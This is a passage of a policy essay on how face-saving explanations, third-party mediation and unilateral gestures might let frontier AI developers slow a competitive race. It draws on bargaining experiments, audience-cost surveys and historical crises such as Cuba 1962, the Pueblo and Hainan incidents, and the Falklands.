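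This logic applies better between a regulator and a developer than between two developers. An official could tell a company privately that the government will restrict its new model unless it waits three months, and the company could then announce the wait as its own decision. Two competitors that privately agreed on the same delay might be breaking antitrust law.

Secrecy may also be impractical. Outsiders can't easily see a delay to internal use, but thousands of employees may know about it, and a listed company may have to tell its shareholders about anything that affects its value. According to a Tufts University report on a diplomacy event, if secrecy lasts too long, domestic audiences may feel blindsided by the deal and ratification can falter. A company's board or Congress might react the same way.

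Even successful secrecy protects only face, not position, and a hidden delay can't persuade competitors to match it, since they don't know about it.

### When the contest hurts

Governments often keep fighting after they recognize that they are losing. In *Every War Must End* (1971), Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later held a senior Pentagon post, looked for much of the explanation inside governments. Leaders who chose the war expect people to blame them for the losses if they stop. Officials who suggest peace risk accusations of treason, and uncertain military estimates leave room for hope.

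This argument applies to AI companies only if executives have tied their own reputations to the race and colleagues who disagree are afraid to speak. The first condition plausibly holds, because a chief executive who has spent billions on computers would find it hard to tell the board that they should sit unused. But advocates of restraint in AI companies speak openly. More than a thousand employees signed the July statement under their own names, and some of their bosses agreed with them. Fear of being called a traitor therefore explains less about AI companies than about wartime cabinets.

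The political scientist William Zartman (2000) argues in *Ripeness* that the parties to a conflict become willing to negotiate only when both believe two things. The first is that they are in a "mutually hurting stalemate", in which neither can escalate to victory and the deadlock is painful to both, though not necessarily equally. The second is that there is a way out, meaning only that a negotiated solution seems possible and the other side seems willing to look for one. Zartman (2007), in *Negotiation and Conflict Management*, says the stalemate pushes the parties into talks and the way out pulls them toward a solution.

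These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and they concern what the parties perceive. A party that is losing badly but doesn't recognize it is not ready to talk. An approaching or just-avoided catastrophe can make the parties recognize sooner how badly they are doing. Zartman notes that the two sides in South Africa in the early 1990s negotiated because of a disaster they expected, not current casualties. That makes his theory more promising for AI, where most of the feared harm has not happened.

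Some critics call the theory circular, saying that observers declare a moment ripe only after talks have succeeded. Zartman replies that observers can look for signs beforehand, such as leaders' complaints about the harm the conflict is doing or remarks that a deal might be possible. He accepts that the theory can't predict when a ripe moment will come.

Zartman also concedes that pain can make people more stubborn. During the Iran hostage crisis, American pressure gave Iran a further reason to resist. He associates this reaction with "true believers", for whom suffering confirms that the cause is worth fighting for. An executive who believes that only his company can build advanced AI safely might likewise respond to a setback by trying harder to win.

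Developers do not meet Zartman's conditions very well. Their models are rarely more than a few months apart, which resembles a stalemate, but a company may think the small gap means it could soon pull ahead. Recursive self-improvement strengthens that hope, because the first company to automate its research might gain a lead that nobody could close. The race also does not hurt developers enough yet. The Hugging Face attack was the kind of near-disaster Zartman has in mind, but four months later investors gave Anthropic $81 billion.

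More pain would not necessarily make everyone slow down. Zartman writes that a hurting stalemate changes the parties' situation from a prisoner's dilemma into a game of chicken, in which the worst outcome for each side is that neither yields. In the earlier game, racing alone is worth 4, mutual slowdown 3, mutual racing 1 and slowing alone 0. If the danger becomes so plain that mutual racing is worth −1, a developer that expects its rival to race does better to slow down, but it would still prefer the rival to be the one that slows. Each developer then benefits from convincing the other that it will never stop, so Schelling's advice about removing one's own escape route becomes attractive again. Pain can make one developer slow down, but getting both to do so requires an arrangement between them.

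### Making the first move

The psychologist Charles Osgood wanted to lower tension without waiting for an agreement. In the Cold War, each superpower was holding out for the other to make concessions. His plan of 1962, called GRIT (graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction), was for one side to begin alone. The Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes his ground rules, which amount to the following procedure:

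1. Announce a conciliatory step before taking it, describe it as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension, and explicitly invite the other side to respond in some form.
2. Carry out the step, and continue with others for a considerable time even if the other side doesn't respond immediately or trouble breaks out elsewhere.
3. Vary the steps across fields such as science, trade, law and disarmament, so that the opponent can't predict where and when the next one will come.
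4. Take larger risks only as the other side reciprocates.

Osgood also insisted that the steps be sincere, because both allies and enemies would soon notice if they weren't. He described the process as "an arms race in reverse". It helps a government save face because answering a friendly gesture doesn't appear to be yielding to a threat. President Kennedy's suspension of atmospheric nuclear tests in 1963 followed a similar pattern, though his national security adviser said much later that he himself had only recently heard of GRIT.

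Anthropic's November measures resemble Osgood's steps in that the company announced them publicly, they cover different activities, and the 14-day wait carries a modest risk. But Amodei calls them experiments, whereas Osgood wanted the first mover to continue for some time even if the other side did not respond. Osgood also favored surprise, which would suit a government better than a listed company, whose investors like to know its plans.

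The main difficulty is that a rival's response depends on its motive. A state that arms itself because it fears attack can relax a little when its enemy shows restraint, but one that hopes to win will treat the restraint as an opportunity. The same is true of developers, and their public statements don't reveal which motive they have. Osgood's rule about starting with small risks at least limits the damage. A developer that tries a 14-day wait and gets no response loses about two weeks but gains some evidence about its rivals.

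## Do face-saving reasons work when they are tested?

Psychologists have tested whether people concede more readily when they can do so without looking weak, mostly with students playing bargaining games. Political scientists have used surveys to test whether a good reason makes the public more forgiving of a leader who backs down. A developer would need both effects, because its managers must be willing to slow down and its investors must accept it. Nearly all the evidence comes from strangers playing for small stakes or citizens reading about hypothetical wars. But experimenters can vary how weak a concession looks without changing anyone's bargaining position, which rarely happens in a real crisis.

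### Giving way in the laboratory

In 1968 the psychologist Bert Brown tested whether people will pay to avenge an embarrassment. His volunteers played a bargaining game against an opponent scripted to take advantage of them. An audience then told some players they had looked foolish and weak, and others that they had looked good. When given a chance to retaliate, the humiliated players did so more often and more severely, even though it meant giving up some of their winnings.

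The opponent had exploited both groups, so they differed mainly in how much face they had lost. This makes Brown's result fairly clean evidence that embarrassment alone can make people act against their material interests. An executive mocked by the press for falling behind might rush out a model at a loss. But unlike Brown's players, an executive answers to a board, which may object to paying for revenge.

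In other bargaining experiments, threats that usually got high compliance worked far less well on players with a strong need to save face, who could take them as personal attacks. This evidence and Kurizaki's model both suggest that a regulator who wants to threaten a developer would do better to do it in private.

Negotiators seem to concede more readily when a third party proposes the concession. Pruitt and Johnson (1970), in *Mediation as an aid to face saving in negotiation*, had 96 undergraduates negotiate and gave some of them a mediator, who suggested settling halfway between the two positions. This produced substantial concessions. The students also conceded more when they were short of time and when the other negotiator had moved quickly toward agreement.

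Students tended to feel weak when they made a concession, and the mediator relieved that feeling, especially in those who were torn about whether to concede. Presumably they could tell themselves they were accepting a reasonable proposal and not giving in to an opponent. But a halfway point is also an obvious place to settle, so some may have conceded because the mediator had solved a practical problem for them. Since the mediator also made students feel less weak, saving face is likely part of the explanation, but probably not all of it.

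In a later experiment, *Style of third party intervention, face-saving and bargaining behavior* (Johnson and Tullar, 1972) compared bargainers who expected a third party to make a nonbinding suggestion, make a binding decision, choose between the bargainers' own proposals, or not intervene. The drawback was that people with a strong need to save face were most conciliatory when they expected no intervention. Expecting a binding decision made agreement most likely among people with little need to save face.

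One possible explanation is that people who worry about looking weak will wait for a third party if they know one is coming, so that they can blame it for the concession. They may also have a material reason to wait. Suppose a seller asks for 100, a buyer offers 40, and both expect a mediator to split the difference at 70. If the seller first comes down to 80, the mediator will propose 60, so conceding early costs the seller 10. A developer that expects a regulator to cut every company's pace by half has a similar reason to go as fast as it can until the order arrives.

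Bigoness, who compared several kinds of intervention under high and low conflict, noted that earlier writers disagreed about compulsory arbitration. Some thought it undermined real bargaining, while others thought the threat of it would make people settle faster.

Laboratory evidence is more favorable to Osgood's plan for a series of announced, unilateral concessions. The psychologist Svenn Lindskold reviewed the experiments in 1978 and concluded that they broadly supported the plan. In many of them, people played the prisoner's dilemma or a similar game against an opponent scripted to be conciliatory. People became more cooperative when the other player announced a friendly move, made it as promised, and continued making such moves.

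In these games, a player who exploits the opponent wins a few points and then faces the same opponent in the next round, whereas a developer may hope to win a lead that ends the competition. Lindskold's review therefore supports trying small first steps with rivals who expect to compete for years, but it gives less reason to expect restraint from a rival that thinks it is about to win.

### What voters think of a broken threat

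The survey experiments began with a direct test of audience costs, the penalty for a broken threat in Fearon's model of crises. In Tomz's *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), Americans read about a country that had invaded its neighbor. In some versions, the president said the United States would stay out, and it did. In others, he threatened to intervene but did nothing when the invasion continued. The United States stayed out of the war in both cases, so any difference in approval of the president measures the penalty for breaking the threat.

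That penalty was 16 percentage points. It was larger when the president had escalated further before backing down, and it was especially clear among politically active people. Davies and Johns later found a penalty among 2,235 British respondents too, though its size varied (*Audience Costs Among the British Public*, 2013).

Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015), in *Backing Out or Backing In?*, added the case that matters most for off-ramps, in which a president changes course after receiving new information. They recruited 2,226 Americans through Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, and randomly assigned them to six versions of the story, two of which included the new information. The table shows the share of each group, about 370 people, who approved of how the president handled the situation.

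| What the president first said | What he then did | Approval with no reason given | Approval after new information |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US would stay out | Stayed out | 51% | Not tested |
| The US would send troops | Stayed out | 29% | 65% |
| The US would send troops | Sent troops | 53% | Not tested |
| The US would stay out | Sent troops | 41% | 51% |

A president who broke his threat without giving a reason did 22 points worse than one who had stayed out from the start and never made a threat. When he cited new information, he did 14 points better than the president who never made a threat. Giving this reason made a 36-point difference, which is a very large effect for a sentence or two in a survey.

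Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz had found a similar but weaker effect in 2012. In their experiment, 33% approved of a president who never got involved, and 39% approved of one who made a threat and then backed down because of new information. That difference was too small to rule out chance. It seems safe to conclude that new information can remove the penalty for backing down, but the evidence that it also brings a reward is weaker.

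The "new information" combined intelligence that the conflict was not in America's interest with agreement among military experts that the country should stay out. Levy and colleagues tested the two separately in a follow-up survey, and each reduced the penalty, the intelligence slightly more. A developer's nearest equivalents would be an alarming test result and outside evaluators who agree that it is alarming. Either might help on its own, so a company could cite a result as a reason to slow down while its evaluators are still arguing about it.

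But the surveys helped the president by presenting the new information as fact. When a company says it has found something worrying, investors have to decide whether to believe it. They may suspect that the company invented a respectable excuse for a disappointing model.

Levy and colleagues also asked people who were given no explanation whether the president had learned something new. People were 8 points less likely to think so if he had backed out of a threat than if he had gone to war after promising not to. If investors are like these respondents, they will not assume that a company had a good reason for slowing down, so the company has to give one.

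OpenAI had this kind of evidence after the Hugging Face attack. Amodei denied that an incident was the reason for Anthropic's delay, and so gave up the excuse with the best experimental support.

### Speeding up again

A developer may also promise to slow down and later change its mind. The closest case in the surveys is a president who promised to stay out of a war and then sent troops. He scored 12 points lower than a president who had threatened to fight and did, but new information narrowed the gap to within 2 points. Voters were fairly forgiving, and Levy and colleagues suggest they may have taken "we will stay out" to mean "for now".

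The same voters thought he had damaged the country's credibility. The share who expected other governments to disbelieve future American promises rose by more than 30 points, about as much as for a broken threat, and new information reduced this only modestly. The survey covered only Americans, so these results are their guesses about what foreign governments would think. If they are right, a developer that resumes racing with a good excuse might satisfy its own investors but lose its competitors' trust. That would be a serious problem for any agreement in which each company slows down because it expects the others to.

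### What exactly does the audience dislike?

A president who has already made a threat has to choose between backing down and fighting. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, pointed out that Tomz had not compared the penalty for backing down with the political damage from going to war. They ran two large experiments on representative samples and measured approval after every outcome of the crisis, including war.

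In the table, a president who has made a threat gets 53% approval if he fights and 29% if he backs down without a reason, so he has a 24-point incentive to fight. If he can cite new information, backing down gets him 65%, so he has a 12-point incentive to back down. A good enough reason can therefore reverse the political incentive as well as soften the embarrassment. However, the story left out how the war went, and a quick victory or heavy casualties would presumably have changed the 53%.

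Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, argued that the usual penalty has two parts. People may punish a leader for saying one thing and doing another (an inconsistency cost) and for having threatened war in the first place (a belligerence cost). A president who threatens war and then backs down can suffer both.

The table also allows a rough version of this split. The difference between staying out and fighting after a threat is 51 − 53 = −2 points, so on average, these respondents did not mind the belligerence. The difference between fighting and backing down is 53 − 29 = 24 points, which is the penalty for inconsistency. The two add up to the 22-point penalty. An average can hide opposite reactions, though, since people who like a tough president may cancel out people who don't. Kertzer and Brutger found that the balance between the two penalties depends on whose support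 the leader relies on.

A chief executive who announces a slowdown can lose face with shareholders and regain it with staff, because she relies on groups that want different things. Some investors would punish her for slowing down after promising to lead, while some employees would punish her for having promised to race at all and would see the slowdown as correcting that mistake.

Voters may also be judging competence. *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019) argues that the stories in earlier surveys did not separate the penalty for an empty threat from other reasons for disapproval. A president who demands that an invasion stop and then watches it continue has failed to achieve his goal, and people might think less of him for that even if they did not care about consistency.

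The survey by Levy and colleagues gives this objection some support. Backing down raised the share who called the president incompetent by more than 30 points, and citing new information as the reason considerably reduced that increase. The reason may have worked by making him look sensible rather than by excusing him from keeping his word. If so, a developer would do better to explain why the delay is a good decision than to say that circumstances forced it to break a promise.

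The subject of the threat also matters. In surveys about tariffs, Casler and Clark's *Trade Rage* found that Americans disapproved when a president threatened to raise them but generally supported him when he backed down. Their analysis suggests that people cared more about avoiding higher prices than about the president's consistency. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to a commercial question.

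Shareholders in an AI company might judge a retreat more harshly than voters judged the president's retreat from his tariff threat. A slowdown would cost shareholders money, at least at first, while the president's retreat spared consumers the cost of the tariff. Members of the public who fear AI and own no shares are more like the consumers, and may welcome a slowdown without much explanation.

### Reasons that Chinese respondents accepted

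New information is only one of the reasons a leader might give. Quek and Johnston (2018), in *Can China Back Down?*, tried five in a survey experiment conducted in China in 2015. Respondents read about an imaginary conflict between China and Japan in which China's leaders decided against using force. Four versions raised approval of the leaders:

- They would use economic sanctions against Japan instead.
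- China is a peaceful nation, and restraint fits its identity.
- War would harm China's economic development.
- The United Nations had offered to mediate, and China accepted.

The fifth version, in which China backed down after American military threats, did not help and may have made respondents more hostile. The result fits the laboratory finding that threats work badly on people who want to save face. A developer would probably find it easier to say that an independent panel had asked it to wait than that a competitor or an angry senator had forced it to.

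Economic sanctions gave the leaders something else to do, which may matter as much as the reason. Lin-Greenberg's *Backing up, not backing down* (2019) directly examines whether leaders who threaten force are penalized less if they then adopt a milder policy, such as sanctions, than if they do nothing. A developer can also substitute one activity for another. When Anthropic moved staff to safety work, for example, investors heard about a new project as well as the postponed one.

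Appeals to the national interest seem to work on Americans as well. *Is There a Trump Effect?* (Evers, Fisher and Schaaf 2019) tested whether President Trump would lose public support for making threats and backing down in a very divided country. Citing the national interest reduced this loss among supporters of both parties. This is encouraging for a developer with a politically mixed audience, although "the national interest" is an awkward reason for a company whose government has been urging it to stay ahead of China.

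Leaders' earlier statements affect how much explaining they have to do. *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (Weiss and Dafoe, 2019) reports two survey experiments in China. Citizens disapproved more of inaction when the government had explicitly threatened force, but they approved of vague, tough-sounding talk even when nothing came of it. A chief executive who says that her company is "building the future" can slow down more easily than one who has promised a particular model by March.

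Emphasizing an opponent's misdeeds is riskier. In *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes*, Dafoe, Liu and colleagues (2022) found that Chinese citizens disapproved more of leaders who failed to act tough if those leaders had invoked foreign provocations. AI executives often justify their pace by warning about a less careful competitor or an authoritarian state. If their audiences react the same way, these warnings make a later slowdown harder to explain, because the company would seem to be giving up the lead to the people it warned about.

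### Do leaders pay in real crises?

These surveys ask people to judge a leader seconds after reading that he broke his word, while real publics have other things to think about. In a 2011 article subtitled "A Penny, Not a Pound", the political scientists Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard argued that audience costs seldom matter in actual crises. They found no case in which a public that favored peace punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. Publics that cared about national honor did so largely regardless of whether the leader had made an explicit threat. Authoritarian governments that democracies threatened did not think about audience costs the way the theory assumes.

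In 2012, the historian Marc Trachtenberg examined about a dozen crises between great powers and similarly found little sign that audience costs had determined how they ended.

Defenders of the theory reply that history is a biased sample. Leaders who expect a large penalty for an empty threat will avoid making one, so historians will rarely see a large penalty. Suppose ten leaders consider making a threat. Five would lose 20 points of approval by backing down, and the other five would lose only 2. If those facing the larger loss make threats only when they are sure to carry them out, every leader who actually backs down will lose 2 points. A historian would conclude that audience costs are tiny, even though fear of them kept half the leaders from making threats they might not carry out. Tomz turned to experiments partly to get around this problem.

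A later statistical model of repeated disputes also treats audience costs as real and estimates them for each country. Its results suggest that governments facing larger audience costs are more willing to start disputes, because their opponents expect them to stand firm.

The reply defends the theory well but leaves much of the practical criticism unanswered. If leaders avoid explicit threats, few of them end up in the position of the president in the surveys, so few need a way out of it. The Chinese finding about vague talk is consistent with this, because it suggests that leaders can sound tough without committing themselves to much.

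Executives have the same freedom. Corporate promises to lead in AI are often as loose as the replies Amodei got from his rivals in September. A company that has promised so little may lose little face by slowing down. Its audience would then judge the slowdown mainly on its merits, as Snyder and Borghard think publics do, and a face-saving reason would do little to change that judgment.

### Managers and failing projects

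The closest evidence about companies comes from research on why managers keep funding projects that are going badly. One explanation is self-justification, in which managers avoid stopping a project they chose because they would have to admit a mistake. In 1992 Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw compared several ways of making it easier to stop.

They had students play the part of an executive at an imaginary beer company. Each student chose which of two products should get extra marketing money, learned that the chosen product had done poorly, and then divided a further sum between the two. The more money students gave to their original choice, the more committed they were to a losing course. Three treatments reduced that commitment:

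1. The experimenters made failure less threatening, so that a bad result reflected less on the student's ability.
2. The students set minimum results in advance, and knew that missing them should lead to a change of policy.
3. The students expected others to judge how carefully they had made the decision, not how it turned out.

Each of these has a counterpart at a frontier developer. A board can tell its chief executive that a delay will not count against her. It can set a trigger before training starts, such as a score on a test for dangerous capabilities, so that stopping carries out an earlier decision and does not look like a loss of nerve. It can also base her bonus on following the safety process rather than on releasing the model first.

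An important weakness of the comparison is that the beer was selling badly. Students who stopped funding it saved their imaginary company money, which they could put into the other product. A frontier developer may have to stop work that might be dangerous even though it makes a lot of money. The students also had no rival waiting to take their customers. Simonson and Staw's treatments should therefore help an executive who suspects that racing is a mistake but can't bring herself to say so, and would do nothing for one who thinks racing is right for her company.

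### Ranking the reasons

The table ranks four reasons a developer might give for slowing down, according to how well experiments support the claim that each one saves face. Shared restraint comes last because the relevant experiments measured whether people cooperated, not whether an audience thought better of them for it. It may still be the most valuable in practice, since it is the only one that also reduces how much ground the developer loses to competitors.

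| Reason | Experimental support | Main doubt for a developer |
|---|---|---|
| New evidence of danger | Strong. Approval of backing down rose from 29% to 65% in the survey by Levy and colleagues, and Levendusky and Horowitz found no penalty when the president cited new information. | Investors may not believe evidence that only the company has seen. |
| A third party's request | Moderate. A mediator made conceding feel less weak in the experiment by Pruitt and Johnson, and UN mediation raised approval in the survey by Quek and Johnston. | People who worry about face may hold out until the third party arrives, as Johnson and Tullar found. |
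| Principle | Limited. An appeal to China's peaceful identity raised approval in the survey by Quek and Johnston. | The appeal may sound insincere from a company that was racing the month before. |
| Shared restraint | Indirect. Lindskold's review found that announced concessions encourage cooperation, and students conceded more to a partner who had moved quickly. | A rival that expects a permanent lead may take advantage. |

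None of these researchers tested the reasons on investors in AI companies, though such a test would be fairly cheap. An experimenter could tell several groups of fund managers about the same three-month delay, give each group a different explanation, and ask what they would pay for the company's shares. Half of each group could also read that competitors had agreed to the same delay. If a good explanation raised the price only when competitors were also delaying, the managers would be worrying mostly about the company falling behind.

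## What happened when governments offered opponents a way out?

Leaders in real crises have much more to lose than students in a bargaining game, but nobody assigns crises to leaders at random, so it is harder to tell why a leader backed down. One can at least ask the same questions about each crisis: what the leader gave up, what the two sides hid or left vague, whom they had to satisfy, whether the retreat lasted, and what harm it did later.

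### The missiles in Cuba and Turkey

In October 1962, American planes photographed nuclear missile sites that the Soviet Union was secretly building in Cuba. President Kennedy announced a naval blockade and prepared to bomb or invade. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. He then also demanded that the United States remove its Jupiter nuclear missiles from Turkey.

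On the night of 27 October, Kennedy sent his brother Robert, the attorney general, to talk alone with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. According to *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy* (1962), Robert Kennedy offered the promise not to invade and said that the missiles in Turkey could also be removed, in four to five months. He said the president could not mention Turkey in public because NATO had formally approved the missiles there, and a unilateral announcement might tear the alliance apart. Robert Kennedy asked for an answer within a day, though he called this "a request, and not an ultimatum". The next day, Khrushchev announced that he was withdrawing the missiles from Cuba.

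The Kennedys refused to put their promise about Turkey in writing. When Khrushchev tried to confirm it by letter, Robert Kennedy handed the letter back, saying that it could do "irreparable harm to my political career" if it ever surfaced (Dobrynin, *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA A F Dobrynin*, 1962). In his own account of that meeting, Kennedy wrote that he had told Dobrynin there could never be any deal over Turkey (Office of the Attorney General, *Memorandum for the Secretary of State from the Attorney General*, 1962).

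The United States kept the promise anyway. Khrushchev had no document to show, but he could expect to find out whether the missiles had gone, since the removal of a missile base is hard to hide. The United States also gave up little, because the Jupiters were obsolete and vulnerable. The National Security Archive (2023) describes how American officials presented the removal as "modernization", with Polaris submarines taking over the Jupiters' job. They also removed the Jupiters from Italy to make the Turkish withdrawal less conspicuous. Turkey's generals were reluctant until Washington reversed a planned cut in military aid, and the last Jupiter in Turkey came down on 24 April 1963.

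Khrushchev had more trouble with his ally Fidel Castro. Nobody had consulted Castro, and he refused to let UN inspectors watch the missiles leave. The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022) recounts that the Soviets had also promised him bombers and nearly 100 smaller nuclear weapons, and that Khrushchev had to send a senior colleague to Havana to withdraw those promises. An AI developer that agreed to slow down without warning its main investor or computer supplier could face similar resistance.

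Because the exchange was secret, Americans also drew the wrong lesson from the crisis. Two weeks after it ended, Pentagon officials who knew nothing of the exchange concluded in a study that the threat of "serious military action" had made the Soviets withdraw. Kennedy encouraged this belief by telling three former presidents that he had rejected a trade over Turkey, and by secretly editing a magazine article that attacked his UN ambassador, Adlai Stevenson, for having favored one. His aides kept silent for more than 25 years, according to the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022). If a developer slowed down because of a private concession, and everyone else credited public pressure, campaigners and officials would probably press harder next time and offer no concession.

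The secrecy hurt Khrushchev more than Kennedy. Khrushchev told the Czechoslovak leader that "we won" because the Americans had promised not to attack Cuba, but he also said he had dropped the demand about Turkey, which hid the best evidence for his claim. When his colleagues removed him, *The Polyansky Report on Khrushchev’s Mistakes in Foreign Policy, October 1964* accused him of passing off a defeat as a victory. Its published passage on Cuba does not mention the Jupiters.

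But Cuba was only part of the case against Khrushchev. According to the Wilson Center's *Stenographic Protocol of the II Plenary Session of the Central Committee* (1964), Poland's leader, Władysław Gomułka, read his party a list of the reasons Soviet officials had given, which were mainly domestic. *The Soviet Union under Brezhnev* likewise finds that the setback had damaged Khrushchev's authority, but that his impulsive and high-handed leadership brought him down. It seems that the bargain strengthened his position in real terms, but that he couldn't use this gain to repair his loss of face.

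### A confession disowned in advance

North Korea seized an American intelligence ship, the USS *Pueblo*, in January 1968. One sailor died, and the North Koreans held the other 82 for 11 months. They demanded that the United States sign a document admitting espionage in North Korean waters, apologizing for it and promising not to do it again. The American government refused, believing that the ship had stayed outside those waters.

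In the spring, Nicholas Katzenbach, the under secretary of state, suggested a way around this. The American negotiator, General Gilbert Woodward, would write on the North Korean document that he had received the crew, and sign only that sentence. *Action Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson* explained that this would let the United States deny that it had accepted the apology and let North Korea argue that the United States had.

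Some officials wanted to negotiate a milder text. Katzenbach objected, writing in *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of State (Katzenbach)* that for any document the United States might sign, "the more patently false the better". People would readily believe that Woodward had signed an absurd confession only to free the crew. A reasonable one that American diplomats had helped to write would be much harder to disown. This is the opposite of Ury's advice to let the other side share in the drafting. That advice suits a party that is supposed to keep the agreement, and Katzenbach wanted to disown this one within hours.

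The North Koreans called the handwritten receipt a "petty stratagem". In December, James Leonard, a State Department official, proposed that Woodward sign the document as it stood but first repudiate it aloud (Wilson Center, *The Pueblo Hostage Crisis*). Washington offered North Korea a choice between this and the receipt. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Korea* (1968) instructed Woodward to say that both offers would expire just before Christmas, and that North Korea would then have to deal with the incoming president, Richard Nixon.

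North Korea chose the repudiated apology. On 23 December, Woodward stated that the document was at odds with the American position and that he was signing "only to free the crew". He then signed it, and the crew walked across the border that morning. The secretary of state, Dean Rusk, called this a "strange procedure" and the document worthless, according to Keesing's Record of World Events' *North Koreans release Crew of U.S.S. "Pueblo"* (1969). Two days before the signing, a North Korean official had told the Soviet ambassador that the Americans had "capitulated", according to *From the Journal of N.G. Sudarikov* (1968).

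Two contradictory statements could settle the matter because they were meant for different audiences. North Korea's government controlled what its people heard, while Americans heard Woodward repudiate the apology. The two sides also made the exchange almost simultaneously, so neither had to trust the other for long. The United States did not get the ship back, and Katzenbach expected lasting damage to its reputation for honesty. In *Action Memorandum From the Under Secretary of State (Katzenbach) to President Johnson*, he judged the harm from a repudiated apology "substantial but not exorbitant".

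### "Very sorry"

On 1 April 2001, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided off the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot, Wang Wei, died. The damaged American plane landed at a Chinese base without permission, and China detained its crew of 24. In *Remembering the 2001 Airplane Incident Between China and the United States*, Tang (2009), then China's foreign minister, recalls telling the American ambassador that the United States must take full responsibility, apologize before China would release anyone, and stop its surveillance flights along the coast.

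American officials blamed the Chinese pilot for the collision and would not apologize for it. But Colin Powell, the secretary of state, insisted from the start on calling it an "accident" and not an "incident". In Goffman's terms this was face-work, because it gave both governments an account in which nobody had meant any harm. Darryl Johnson, a State Department official who worked on the crisis, describes in ADST's *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries* (2016) how the two sides then negotiated a letter line by line.

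In the final text of *Letter from Ambassador Prueher to Chinese Minister of Foreign Affairs Tang*, Prueher (2001) told the Chinese people and the pilot's family that "we are very sorry for their loss". He was also "very sorry" that the plane had entered Chinese airspace and landed without verbal clearance. He didn't say who had caused the collision. The two governments would meet a week later to discuss it, and Prueher acknowledged that China intended to raise the surveillance flights there, without committing the United States to anything.

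The diplomats agreed on the wording only in English, so each government could translate it as it liked. The American embassy translated "very sorry" as *feichang baoqian*. Chinese state media used *shenbiao qianyi*, which *‘Very Sorry’ Proves to Be Key Phrase* in the Los Angeles Times translated as expressing "a profound apology". Beijing had demanded a stronger word, *daoqian*, which neither translation used, although state media used it when describing the letter.

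By 2001, some Chinese readers could find the original letter online. In *Some Chinese Are Reading U.S. Letter for What It Is* (Los Angeles Times, 2001), a student said it was "all a word game", and others blamed their government for backing down. Some American commentators thought the letter had gone too far. The audiences had begun to overlap, which made the ambiguity less useful than it had been in 1968.

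The letter secured the crew's release after 11 days, and China returned the plane some months later. China saved some face but got no concession on whether American planes could fly surveillance missions off its coast. That dispute remained unsettled, and Tang notes that the flights resumed almost immediately.

### Iran and the United Nations ceasefire

Iraq invaded Iran in 1980. Within two years Iran had recovered most of its lost territory, but its leader, Ayatollah Khomeini, carried the war into Iraq and demanded Saddam Hussein's removal. In July 1987, the UN Security Council passed Resolution 598, which called for a ceasefire, a withdrawal to the recognized borders and the release of prisoners. Iran wanted the UN to name Iraq as the aggressor. The resolution left the embarrassing question of blame open and asked the secretary-general to explore having an impartial body look into who was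 responsible.

For a year Iran neither accepted nor rejected the resolution. In that time Iraqi missiles hit Tehran, Iraqi troops retook the Faw peninsula with the help of chemical weapons, and the US Navy sank Iranian ships in the Gulf. On 3 July 1988, an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. Iran accepted the resolution two weeks later. Khomeini compared the decision to drinking poison, but said he had made it on the advice of the country's political and military experts. The Americans surveyed by Levy and colleagues accepted a similar excuse.

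The wording of Resolution 598 hadn't changed, so it can't explain why Iran accepted the resolution in 1988 and not in 1987. Exhaustion and defeat are the obvious reasons. But the resolution allowed Khomeini to give way to the United Nations rather than to Saddam, and the text was already there when he needed it. This is close to what Zartman means by ripeness.

Iran's retreat held, but its results came slowly. Iraq, now winning, kept fighting until a ceasefire took effect under UN observers on 20 August 1988. Iraqi troops stayed on some Iranian land until 1990, when Saddam had invaded Kuwait and wanted a quiet border with Iran. In December 1991, more than two years after Khomeini's death, the secretary-general reported that Iraq had been responsible for starting the war. Iran could have had the same terms a year earlier, with many fewer dead.

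For AI developers, the lesson is to write the terms of a slowdown before anyone wants them. A company that has just had a serious accident may be ready to slow down for only a few weeks. If outside experts have already published terms that every developer could accept, the company can sign immediately instead of negotiating while its investors' alarm wears off.

### The Falklands

Mediators offered Argentina several ways out of the Falklands conflict in 1982, but it accepted none of them in time. Its military government occupied the Falkland Islands, a British territory that Argentina claimed, on 2 April. Britain sent a fleet that needed several weeks to arrive, and in that time the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, flew between London and Buenos Aires with a plan. Both sides would withdraw, an interim administration with American participation would supervise the islands, and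 talks would settle their future by the end of the year. Peru's president and then the UN secretary-general proposed variations on this plan.

These plans would have spared Argentina the embarrassment of simply handing the islands back to Britain, but they did not settle who would own them, which was what the two governments were fighting over. Argentina wanted a guarantee of eventual sovereignty, or at least interim rules that would let Argentines move in and buy land. Britain insisted on respecting the wishes of the islanders, who wanted to stay British. Unlike the vagueness about blame that let both governments claim to be right at Hainan, vagueness about ownership gave each side reason to fear that it would withdraw and then lose the islands for good.

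Domestic audiences made compromise harder for both governments. Huge crowds in Buenos Aires had cheered the invasion, and General Leopoldo Galtieri, the president, would have disappointed them by backing down. He also shared power with the heads of the navy and air force and could not settle alone. Britain's prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, faced a Parliament that was furious about the occupation. On 2 May a British submarine sank the cruiser *General Belgrano*, killing 323 people, which made a compromise even harder for Argentina to accept. Britain made a last offer on 17 May, withdrew it three days later when Argentina's reply fell short, and landed troops. Argentina surrendered on 14 June, after about 900 people had died, and Galtieri lost office within days.

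Mediators could run into the same trouble if they proposed an AI slowdown that left open which developer would be ahead at the end. Each developer might accept a vague account of why it was slowing down, but would be much less likely to accept vagueness about whether its rivals could keep training in the meantime.

### What can these crises prove?

In every case that ended in a settlement, the side that gave way got something besides a face-saving story. The table lists the story and what else that side got separately. It also lists the pressure on that side, because pressure alone might explain why it gave way.

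| Who gave way | Pressure to do so | What it gained in substance | What protected its face |
|---|---|---|---|
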